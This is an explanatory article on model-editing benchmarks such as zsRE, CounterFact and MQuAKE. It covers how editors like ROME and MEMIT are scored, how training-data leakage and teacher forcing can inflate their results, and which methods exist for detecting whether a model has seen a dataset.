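# Training-data leakage in model-editing benchmarks and the use of older open-weight models

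## What is model editing and how is it tested?

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it. Some of the facts a model learns from its fixed training text are wrong or go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is usually too expensive. An editor is an algorithm that takes a trained model and one or more new facts, and returns a model that should give the new answers. Most studies use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many editors need to read the parameters and overwrite some of them.

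*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as an input $x_e$ and a desired output $y_e$ that the unedited model $f$ does not already produce for that input. The edited model should produce $y_e$ for $x_e$ and for equivalent inputs, mainly rewordings, and respond to all other inputs exactly as $f$ did.

### Facts and edits

Most studies deal with facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" expresses the subject and the relation, and the model recalls the fact if it continues with the object. An edit replaces only the object, for example changing "basketball" to "baseball".

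This format leaves out mathematical, spatial and procedural knowledge. It also represents facts in only one direction, so an editor has to treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two separate facts.

Some editors keep new facts in an outside memory or in extra parameters, and some train a second network to predict weight changes. Locate-then-edit methods directly compute a change to the model's existing weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced one of the best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they scrambled the subject's name with noise, restored the model's internal states one at a time, and recorded which restorations brought back the right answer. The decisive states were in middle layers, at the last token of the subject (a token is a word or a piece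 of one). Each of those layers contains a weight matrix $W$ that ROME treats as a look-up table from key vectors to value vectors. To edit a fact, ROME picks one such layer and computes a key for the subject by averaging the layer's activations over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new object. Finally, it solves for a new matrix that maps this key to this value while changing the output for other keys as little as possible.

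MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, does the same for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue one objective. ROME requires the new key to hit its value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small squared error. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the MEMIT version, which many later methods vary, as a search for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

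$$\sum_{i}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum pushes the layer to map the key $k_i$ of each edited subject to its new value $m_i$. The second penalizes any change in the layer's output for the keys $k_j$ of other text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Nobody can list the keys that a model learned in training, so ROME and MEMIT estimate them from a sample of Wikipedia text.

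### The two main datasets

zsRE is short for zero-shot relation extraction, and it began as something else. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to train systems that pull facts out of sentences. They took relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and paid crowd workers to write question templates for them, such as "What is x's alma mater?". After checking, they had 1,192 templates for 120 relations. Filling in the names gave them more than 30 million examples, with answers from Wikipedia sentences. Editing researchers adopted the questions in 2021, and soon added to each record an unrelated question, picked at random, to check that an edit leaves other facts alone.

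CounterFact, a dataset built for model editing, came out with ROME in 2022 and has 21,919 records. Each record takes a true Wikidata fact and pairs its object with a false one of the same kind, such as one city with another. The editing method must make the model give the false object instead of the true one, which is called a counterfactual edit. Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt and usually ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the true object.

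The ROME paper prints one sample record from each dataset:

| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| New answer | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false; the true answer is Ankara) |
| A rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| A prompt whose answer should stay the same | When did the wave hill walk off end (16 August 1975) | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in (Ankara) |

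Apart from whether the new fact is true or false, the designs differ most in the last row. An imprecise edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow may well move the Turkish Red Crescent there too, because the model represents the two in similar ways. The edit is much less likely to change the model's answer about the date of the Wave Hill walk-off, and Meng and colleagues found that zsRE's random questions hardly detect damage to the model.

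### Scoring one record

Take the Gazi University record. Let $p$ be the edit prompt and $P'$ the probabilities that the edited model assigns. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Edit success, which some papers call efficacy or reliability, is

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\,P'(\text{Glasgow}\mid p) > P'(\text{Ankara}\mid p)\,\big].$$

Generalization asks the same of the two rewordings $r_1$ and $r_2$:

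$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathbb{1}\big[\,P'(\text{Glasgow}\mid r_i) > P'(\text{Ankara}\mid r_i)\,\big].$$

Specificity, or locality, turns the inequality round for the ten neighbourhood prompts $n_1,\dots,n_{10}$, where Ankara should still win:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}\big[\,P'(\text{Ankara}\mid n_j) > P'(\text{Glasgow}\mid n_j)\,\big].$$

Suppose that after the edit the model gives Glasgow a probability of 0.60 on the edit prompt and Ankara 0.05, so edit success is 1. If Glasgow is more probable than Ankara on one of the two rewordings, generalization is 0.5. If Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow on eight of the ten neighbours, specificity is 0.8. Researchers average each score over all the records and often combine the three averages into a harmonic mean, which falls further than an ordinary mean when one score is weak. If every record had these scores, the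 harmonic mean would be 0.71 and the ordinary mean 0.77.

An editing method can raise one score while lowering another, so edit success alone is not enough to judge it. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 100% edit success on CounterFact, but specificity fell from 78.1% before the edit to 40.4%. ROME also reached 100% edit success, and specificity fell only to 75.4%.

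Specificity is measured in two ways. The formula above compares the edited model's answers with the true facts. Yao and colleagues instead compare them with the unedited model's answers, counting how often $f_{\text{edited}}(n) = f(n)$ on unrelated inputs. The two measures can disagree when the unedited model's answer was wrong.

### Comparing probabilities or matching the answer

zsRE has no false object to compare with, so its standard test is a form of exact match. The new answer has to be the model's top choice:

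$$\mathbb{1}\big[\,o^{*} = \arg\max_{o} P'(o\mid p)\,\big],$$

where $o^{*}$ is the new object. This is a harder test than the comparison. Imagine an edited model that gives Glasgow 0.02, Ankara 0.01 and Istanbul 0.50. The edit counts as a success under the probability comparison, since Glasgow beats Ankara, and as a failure under exact match. Anyone who asked that model where Gazi University has its headquarters would most likely hear "Istanbul".

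The scoring method can change how editors rank. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested four editors on CounterFact with GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT ranked first by probability comparison, with an accuracy of 0.866. It ranked last, with 0.312, when the test was whether each token of the expected answer was the model's most probable token.

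Most studies use that token-by-token check to apply exact match to answers longer than one token. They usually do this with teacher forcing, which means scoring each answer token while feeding the model the correct preceding tokens. Suppose an editor has to install the answer "New York City", and each word is one token.

1. The model sees the question. Its top choice for the first token is "Boston", which is wrong.
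2. The scorer discards "Boston" and feeds in "New". The model's top choice is now "York", which is right.
3. The scorer feeds in "New York", and the model's top choice is "City", right again.

The score is two thirds, and much of it comes from "York" tending to follow "New" whatever the question was. Under free generation (autoregressive decoding), the model would answer "Boston" and continue from that word, so the edit would fail.

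In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of scoring inflates editors' results. They tested six editors on three open-weight models, first in the usual way and then with free generation and a language model as judge. Average edit success dropped from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Teacher forcing explains only part of the drop, because they also changed the prompt format, the stopping rule and the metric, but they identify it as one of the two largest causes. The other is cutting the model's output to the length of the expected answer, which hides any nonsense that follows. Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), treats free generation as a core measure, but older scores and many current ones are still based on teacher forcing.

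### Why CounterFact was made

An edit is a weak test of an editing method if the model was already likely to give the new answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier tests often had this flaw. On question-answering tasks, researchers had taken each new answer from the model's own beam search, which produces a shortlist of likely answers. The model's original answer came from the same shortlist, so the edits were easy. Hase and colleagues found that turning wrong answers into correct ones was harder, and concluded that the field had overestimated its methods.

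Meng and colleagues cite this complaint as a reason for building CounterFact. They wanted edits that start from a low score, as false statements about real subjects normally do. Pohl and colleagues say more bluntly that zsRE was too easy because unedited models often already gave the edit targets high scores.

The pre-edit baseline, the unedited model's score on the same test, shows the difference. The figures below for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J come from the ROME and MEMIT papers, and those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, come from Liu and colleagues.

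| Unedited model | "Edit success" on zsRE | "Edit success" on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-J | 26.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | 7.6% |

Scores in the same row are not comparable across the two datasets. GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on both, but the zsRE score reflects how often the model's top choice matched the expected answer, while the CounterFact score is the share of records for which the false object already had a higher probability than the true one. A model with no information about the subjects would be guessing between two objects and might score near 50%, so a low score on CounterFact suggests that the model has learned some of the true facts.

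From the older models to the newer ones, the zsRE baseline rises and the CounterFact baseline falls, most likely because the newer models know more true facts. The trend is rough, since the three rows come from different experiments. An editor that left Llama 3 unchanged would still score 38.1% on zsRE, though some of that may come from teacher forcing.

CounterFact solves this problem only if the model has not seen its false answers in training. Meng and colleagues described them as assertions that a model would not have observed in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. That is safe to say of GPT-2 XL, which is older than the dataset, but it is an assumption for a model trained after 2022, because the CounterFact records, including one that pairs Gazi University with the false answer Glasgow, have been on the public web since then. The zsRE questions have been there since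 2017, and their answers were in Wikipedia before that.

All the scores above assume that the model did not learn the test answers in training. A model that already answers "1958" passes the Panzer 58 test without any edit, and the pass is credited to the editor. If a model has trained on the CounterFact file itself, Glasgow's score may not be low before the edit, and nobody can tell how much of the later success is due to the editor. According to Liu and colleagues, this worry keeps editing researchers away from the newest models.

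## What counts as leakage in an editing benchmark?

Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when a model's training data includes test items or information that gives away their answers. Researchers differ on what counts. In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) count any case in which a model had the chance to learn from a benchmark's own data, and they look mainly for exact runs of text. By that definition, a model that learned the Panzer 58's date from Wikipedia but was never trained on zsRE is not contaminated.

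*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a wider definition that suits editing better. Under this definition, contamination inflates a score whenever clues to the answer reach the system "by a route other than the capability claimed". In an edit test, the capability claimed is the editor's, so a model that answers "1958" from its own training passes by another route, regardless of where in the training data the date appeared.

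### Four ways an answer can reach the model

Angulo and colleagues sort training-time leakage into four types, by whether the leaked information is about the test item itself, the source behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern of the items. They add a fifth type, answers a system finds during the test run, but this doesn't apply to standard edit tests because they give the model no tools to look anything up.

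Angulo and colleagues call leakage of a test item direct if keeping the dataset private would have prevented it, even if the item was translated or paraphrased. This is the kind of leakage most people have in mind. Suppose a crawl of public code repositories picked up the CounterFact file, and a company trained a model on the crawl. The Gazi University record contains every prompt used in the test, with Glasgow in a field named "target_new" and Ankara in one named "target_true", so the model would have trained on the whole test, answers included. The ROME paper prints this record in its appendix, so a collection of research papers could contain it too.

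A text search can easily miss such a leak. CounterFact stores the edit prompt with a gap, "The headquarters of {} is in", and keeps the subject and the two objects in separate fields. The full sentence "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow" appears nowhere in the record, so a search of the training data for that sentence would not find the record.

Derivative leakage occurs when a model has been trained on the text behind a test but not on the test itself. For zsRE, that text is Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia could learn that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service in 1958, even if zsRE had been kept private. Angulo and colleagues regard benchmarks built on public evidence as contaminated from the moment they are created. zsRE fits that description, since all its edits install true facts.

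Temporal leakage occurs when a model's training data already includes the real-world change that an edit is meant to introduce. In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 to find facts that had really changed. Most of the differences were only changes in how Wikidata classifies things, so they picked six relations by hand, and the resulting edits are all changes of office-holder. One of them replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the UK's head of government. This fact was new to GPT-J, which came out in 2021. For a model trained on text from 2023, ordinary journalism in the training data would already have included it, so an editing method that did nothing would pass. Sunak left office in 2024, so an even newer model may give a third name, and the edit would then install an outdated fact.

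The example does not fit the taxonomy perfectly. Angulo and colleagues describe events that settle an answer after the question is written, whereas Zhong and colleagues wrote their question after Sunak took office. The relevant date for an edit test is the model's knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing, and the change has to come later than that.

Even when an edit reflects an event after the model's training cutoff, the new answer may already appear in the training data. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) illustrates editing with a change of US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff could not include the result of the 2024 election, but it would include years of text from Trump's first term.

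Distributional leakage is the hardest to identify, because the items are new to the model and only their pattern is familiar. CounterFact is very regular. Meng and colleagues took its prompts from ParaRel, an earlier collection of hand-written templates, and reused the same few templates for every record with a given relation. The records cover about 34 relations, each with about 60 different objects. A model that has trained on a lot of text in this format may have learned to complete any headquarters prompt with a city. An editing method would then only have to shift the model from one likely city to another.

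The ROME experiments give some idea of how much familiarity with a pattern can raise scores, although there the editor had the familiarity, rather than the model being edited. MEND, an editor that relies on a second network, reached 75.9% edit success on zsRE when that network had trained on general Wikipedia text, and 99.4% when it had trained on zsRE's own training records. On CounterFact, the same kind of tuning raised generalization from 65.4% to 97.0% but lowered specificity from 37.9% to 5.5%, apparently because the tuned network had learned to give the new answer for almost any subject.

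Without seeing a model's training data, it is difficult to tell whether the model has seen specific test items or has only learned the patterns they follow. Qian and colleagues changed the numbers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.8% to 39.4%. They took such drops as a sign that many models had trained on GSM8K. But a model that had only learned the usual patterns of these problems might do just as badly. Harder arithmetic probably also explains part of the drop; in one problem, for example, 5 days of saving became 76.

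The boundaries between the four forms are also new and have had little testing. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders read 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and record what each document disclosed about contamination and test conditions. Their median agreement across the eight recorded items was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because the documents rarely mention some forms of leakage, which left little to agree on. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types.

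### What an edit test needs the model to know

An editing benchmark only works if the model has already learned some of the answers before the test and has not learned others, unlike an ordinary exam, where seeing the answers beforehand gives a student an unfair advantage.

| | Example from CounterFact | Should the unedited model know it? | Effect of that knowledge on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
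| Old fact | Gazi University has its headquarters in Ankara | Yes | Edit success starts low, so a pass after the edit reflects a real change |
| New fact | Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow | No | Edit success and generalization are already high before any edit |
| Neighbouring fact | The Turkish Red Crescent has its headquarters in Ankara | Yes | Specificity starts high, so damage from the edit shows up as a drop |

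An edit can replace a fact only if the model has already learned it. If a model has learned nothing about Gazi University, the edit adds a fact instead, which is a different and possibly easier task. To avoid this problem, Zhong and colleagues, whose questions combine several facts (such as who is married to the British Prime Minister), first asked GPT-J for each fact separately. They threw out every combination that included a fact it could not recall. Passing this filter doesn't guarantee that another model can recall the same facts. Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model, could recall all the facts it needed in only 62.4% of their counterfactual test cases.

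Knowing a fact is also a matter of degree. Meng and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly for their experiments on where the model stores facts. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 27.0%.

For the new fact, a filter must instead keep only the questions that the model gets wrong before the edit. Yang and colleagues filtered this way for each model they tested on QAEdit, an editing dataset they built from three collections of ordinary questions. In the same study, they used the established test sets for zsRE and CounterFact without this filter.

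Liu and colleagues note that the usual specificity measures rest on the unstated assumption that the unedited model gets neighbouring facts right. If it does not, specificity can be low even though the edit did no harm.

Whether prior knowledge counts as leakage depends on which fact the model already knows. A model that has learned Wikipedia well is a good subject for CounterFact, where it should know the true facts, but a poor one for zsRE, where the edits themselves are true facts that Wikipedia contains. Older and smaller models are less likely to have been trained on the new facts, but they also tend to know fewer of the old and neighbouring facts that the test relies on.

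### What a false answer blocks

Meng and colleagues chose false answers to make the edits difficult, and that choice also prevents most leakage of facts. For example, neither Wikipedia nor the news places Gazi University in Glasgow, and the university is unlikely to move there. Further training on true text should only make a model more likely to answer Ankara, as the test requires.

The dataset file does leak the edit, because it pairs Gazi University with Glasgow. It also contains the true answer, Ankara, so the leak is hard to detect. Suppose a model gives Ankara a probability of 0.30 on the edit prompt and Glasgow 0.001. After training on the file, it gives Ankara 0.35 and Glasgow 0.10. Ankara is still more probable, so the pre-edit baseline does not change, and neither does the exposure rate, which is the share of questions that an unedited model already answers with the edit target.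 But Glasgow is now a hundred times as probable as before, and an editor may need a much smaller weight change to make it the top answer. A smaller change would probably also do less damage to the neighbours, so the leak could improve specificity as well as edit success. The size of the effect is uncertain and would presumably depend on how often the model saw the file in training.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a dataset private prevents only direct leakage. CounterFact's false answers largely prevent leakage from sources and later events, but not direct leakage. A private counterfactual dataset would address all three, leaving only leakage from familiar patterns.

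### Other meanings of "leakage"

Editing papers also use "leakage" for problems unrelated to training data. Yang and colleagues write that teacher forcing and cutting the output to the target length "leak ground truth information". Both practices reveal part of the answer during the test, which can inflate any model's scores regardless of its training data, so switching to an older model would not help.

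Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, use "knowledge leakage" for the unintended changes that an edit makes to a model's existing knowledge. They measure it as

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert_F ,$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys for what the model knew before the edit, $V_0$ holds the matching values, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since $V_0 = WK_0$, the expression reduces to $\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert_F$, and its square is the quantity that MEMIT penalizes.

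AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method, should in theory reduce this to zero, because it allows only weight changes that don't affect the outputs for $K_0$. In practice, the keys usually cover every direction, so no nonzero change meets that condition. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the keys barely use as if they were unused, and each edit slightly disturbs the old knowledge as a result. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, the disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. In model editing, this is usually called a loss of specificity.

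*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) uses "indirect knowledge leakage" in a different sense, to mean that the old fact can still be deduced after the edit. For example, after an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, the model may still place him in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so a few questions in a row can recover the original answer. In the paper's case study of AlphaEdit, this happened in more than 80% of the samples. This kind of leakage is a weakness of the edit and can occur even if the model was never trained on the test.

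## Have language models seen the editing datasets?

A language model cannot have trained on an editing dataset that did not exist when its training ended, and an open-weight model's released parameters stay fixed. If a model came out after a dataset, the dates show only that the model could have trained on it.

### What the dates allow

The zsRE questions date from June 2017, CounterFact from February 2022 and MQuAKE, the multi-step dataset by Zhong and colleagues, from May 2023.

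| Model | Release | Training text | zsRE questions | CounterFact | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | Unpublished; web pages linked on Reddit up to December 2017, without Wikipedia | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | The Pile, a public corpus from 2020 | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | Unpublished; stated cutoff March 2023 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
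| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Unpublished; stated cutoff December 2023 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Unpublished; no stated cutoff | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Unpublished; no stated cutoff | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The questions and answers in the zsRE edit test come from 2017, but *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the rest of each record to other sources. The rewordings come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. The unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches that Google published in 2019. Editing researchers adopted zsRE only in 2021, so neither GPT-2 XL nor GPT-J can have seen the full edit test.

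The original questions could be in GPT-2 XL's training data only if someone had posted a link to them on Reddit by the end of 2017. OpenAI also excluded Wikipedia from that data, so it contains less of the text behind the answers, although other websites repeat much of what is on Wikipedia. It is more plausible that GPT-J was trained on the 2017 questions, because the Pile includes code from GitHub as well as Wikipedia, and anyone with a copy of the Pile can check whether it contains them.

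Both older models finished training before CounterFact existed. Even ParaRel, the source of its prompt templates, dates from 2021, after the Pile.

The newer models could all have trained on CounterFact. Their developers report corpora of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, but have not published them, so nobody outside the companies can check for the dataset. Even a developer who tried to exclude it might fail. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and that a model can also absorb them by training on another model's output. zsRE already has such a derivative in KnowEdit, a collection of editing datasets.

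MQuAKE is less likely to be in Llama 3 8B's training data, because Meta puts that model's cutoff two months before the dataset came out. However, the cutoff applies to the pretraining text, and Meta later trained the chat version on further data.

### What unedited models already answer

In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured each dataset's exposure rate by asking five models its questions directly and counting the correct answers. They compared older datasets with CRAFT, their own collection of recent Chinese statistics and company accounts. They also included EvoWiki, a Wikipedia-based dataset that separates unchanged ("stable"), changed ("evolved") and new ("uncharted") facts.

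| Exposure rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-chat | Doubao-1.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 43.98 | 23.48 | 22.45 | 52.47 | 26.77 |
| MQuAKE-T (real changes) | 35.46 | 76.21 | 46.11 | 42.58 | 76.09 |
| EvoWiki, stable | 28.45 | 42.37 | 25.90 | 39.76 | 12.32 |
| EvoWiki, evolved | 8.07 | 16.22 | 6.43 | 10.24 | 5.08 |
| EvoWiki, uncharted | 8.19 | 22.62 | 7.39 | 16.02 | 3.43 |
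| CRAFT, statistics | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| CRAFT, finance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the older datasets leak. The rates support this if leakage is defined broadly: on zsRE, between a fifth and a half of the edits would install an answer the model already outputs. The rates do not show that any model trained on the zsRE file, because the answers are also in Wikipedia. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL, which cannot have seen the edit test, scored 22.2% on zsRE before any edit. Llama-3.1-8B's 22.45% is almost the same, although the two studies scored answers differently.

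The rates on MQuAKE-T don't rise with the date of the model. They should if they measured only what had happened by the time of training, because the dataset's edits come from changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. Mistral-7B, from September 2023, answered 76% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B, which trained on later text, answered 46%. GPT-3.5 answered 35%, even though OpenAI gives its cutoff as September 2021, only five months into that period.

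Some of the edits are now out of date. One changes the head of the Scottish government to Humza Yousaf, who left the post in 2024, so a model trained on later text may output his successor's name and count as unexposed. That might lower DeepSeek-chat's rate, but it cannot explain the rate for Llama 3.1, whose training text stops in December 2023.

The scoring is a more likely explanation. Mistral-7B also has the highest rate on all three parts of EvoWiki, ahead of the far larger and newer DeepSeek-chat. If a response counts as correct whenever it contains the expected name, a model that writes long responses has an advantage. Tang and colleagues give neither their prompt nor their rule for matching answers, so this is a guess.

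The rates on MQuAKE-T could also be too low. Tang and colleagues used 5,604 questions from it, three times the dataset's 1,868 cases. Each case has three multi-step questions, so they probably asked those, such as who is married to the British Prime Minister, and not about the single facts that the edits change. A model can recall every fact in such a chain and still get the multi-step question wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J on their counterfactual cases, which they had filtered so that the model could recall every single fact. It answered only 40.5% of them correctly, even though it needed to get just one of the three wordings right.

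Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for another model in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 60.8% of the two-step MQuAKE-T cases before any edit, and they attribute this to training text that already contained many of the "new" facts. They counted a case as solved if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly. A model that answered each wording correctly 27% of the time, independently of the others, would get about the same score, because $1-(1-0.27)^3 \approx 0.61$. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the rates in the table, which seem to count each question separately.

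A model can also have learned both the old and the new answer, which an exposure rate doesn't show because it is based only on the answer the model gives. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an edited Qwen2.5 named Isaac Herzog as Israel's head of state, then retracted that and named his predecessor, Reuven Rivlin, as the current one. Herzog took office in 2021, so the model's training text very likely covered both men.

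### How the question is asked

zsRE shows how far the measured rate depends on the method. Three studies tested unedited models of the Llama 3 family on it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of answer tokens predicted correctly under teacher forcing (Liu and colleagues) | 38.1% |
| Direct question (Tang and colleagues) | 22.45% |
| The model must generate the listed answer, and the listed answers to the neighbouring questions too | 144 of 19,086 items, or 0.75% |

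The last result comes from *SUIT* (2025), which studied an editing method and tried to keep only the items a model already knew. *SUIT* attributes the collapse to the format. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, so the next word is the answer. zsRE's prompts are questions, and a model often begins its reply with other words, which a check of the first few tokens counts as a failure. Requiring the neighbouring answers as well makes the test much harder still. The three studies did not use exactly the same model or version of the dataset, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

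The near-zero rates on CRAFT need the same caution. A typical question is about China's money supply at the end of July 2024, and the expected answer is 3033060.78, in units of 100 million yuan. Few models would recall that figure even after reading it. One of the sample edits is about the July 2023 value, which was public more than a year before DeepSeek released the version tested here, so a low rate reflects obscure facts as well as recent ones. None of the four non-zero rates on the statistics questions corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 4,468. Tang and colleagues may have given partial credit or used a different total, but the rates are close to zero either way.

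EvoWiki offers a fairer comparison because all its questions are about the kind of facts Wikipedia covers. All five models scored roughly two to four times as high on stable facts as on changed ones. We would expect this if using facts newer than a model's training data protects a test from leakage. The protection is only partial, though, since Mistral-7B still correctly answered 16% of the questions about changed facts and 23% of those about new ones.

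### Detecting the dataset itself

To show that a model trained on CounterFact, and did not just learn the same facts from other text, an investigator has to find the dataset's records in the training text or some trace of them in the model.

Searching the training text is the most direct method. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual versions, which look for shared runs of 13 words, shared runs of 50 characters or the complete test item. The two fixed lengths suit long exam questions better than edit prompts. "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow" has 8 words and 49 characters, so it is too short for either. A search for shorter runs would catch it, but would also match sentences from other sources that contain the same phrase. It would be better to search for something that only the dataset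 contains, such as the field name "target_new" close to the words "Gazi University".

Search also misses paraphrased items, and it requires access to the training corpus, which rules out Llama 3 and the Qwen models. OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, is public and includes text from after 2022. Searching it for CounterFact records would at least show whether the file gets into a modern corpus.

Without the corpus, investigators look at the probabilities a model assigns. Such tests for whether a model trained on a given text go by the name of membership inference. The simplest one uses the model's average loss on the text, on the theory that a model finds familiar text less surprising. Another, Min-K%, looks only at the most surprising tokens. If $L$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, the score is

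$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

A text from the model's training data should contain fewer very improbable tokens and so get a higher score, but text that is easy to predict also gets a high score. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews the evidence against these tests. Duan and colleagues tried them on models of up to 12 billion parameters, comparing training documents with held-out documents from the same corpus, and the tests did barely better than chance. Das and colleagues explained that earlier results had looked so good because researchers had often compared old documents from the training data with new documents from outside it, which a classifier could separate by topic and style without using the model.

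A test by Oren and colleagues avoids this problem. The order of items in a dataset is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions has probably trained on the file. The test could apply to CounterFact, whose 21,919 records have a fixed order, but it would not detect records that entered the training data one at a time, in paraphrase or in another format.

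Braun instead trained a simple classifier to tell suspect items from reference items using the model's internal activations, then tested whether it did better than differences in the text alone would allow. He found no evidence of contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result looked significant at first, with $p = 0.0075$, but this rose to $p = 0.0745$ once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in his own correction. Because the method missed known contamination, these results do not show that the other models were clean.

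He requires that someone who saw only the text be unable to tell the reference items from the benchmark items, and that requirement is still useful. Most benchmarks have no such reference items. CounterFact could have them, because its false answers are close to arbitrary. An investigator could pair Gazi University with another wrong city whose name is about as common as Glasgow, do the same for every record, and count how often the model assigns a higher probability to the published wrong answer than to the substitute. A model that was not trained on the file should do so about half the time. If the 21,919 records were independent, chance would rarely move that share by more than 0.7 percentage points. Many records share a relation, so the real margin would be wider. No published study seems to have tried this.

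### Audits without access to probabilities

Users of many commercial models can see only the text the models generate. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such models, based on the observation that examples from the same dataset help a model predict unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt its recall of memorized text.

The auditor asks the model for the next token at selected points in a document, once with the document alone and once with extracts from three similar documents in front. At each point $j$ the extra context can turn a wrong prediction into a right one ($\delta_j = 1$), turn a right one into a wrong one ($\delta_j = -1$) or make no difference ($\delta_j = 0$). The contamination score is

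$$S = \frac{1-\mu}{2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the non-zero $\delta_j$. It equals the share of changes that were for the worse. In an example with a small model, Pythia-410M, context helped at 2 points and hurt at 11 in a patent text from the training data, for a score of $11/13$, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it helped at 10 points and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues pick 16 promising ones per document. With 100 documents, the audit needs at most 3,200 queries. They tested it on 11 open models whose training data is public, and used AUC to measure how well it separated seen datasets from unseen ones. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

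| Method | Needs probabilities? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Yes | 0.585 |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 |
| Loss corrected for how well the text compresses (zlib) | Yes | 0.759 |
| Change in probability when context is added (CoDeC) | Yes | 0.961 |
| Lau and colleagues | No | 0.952 |

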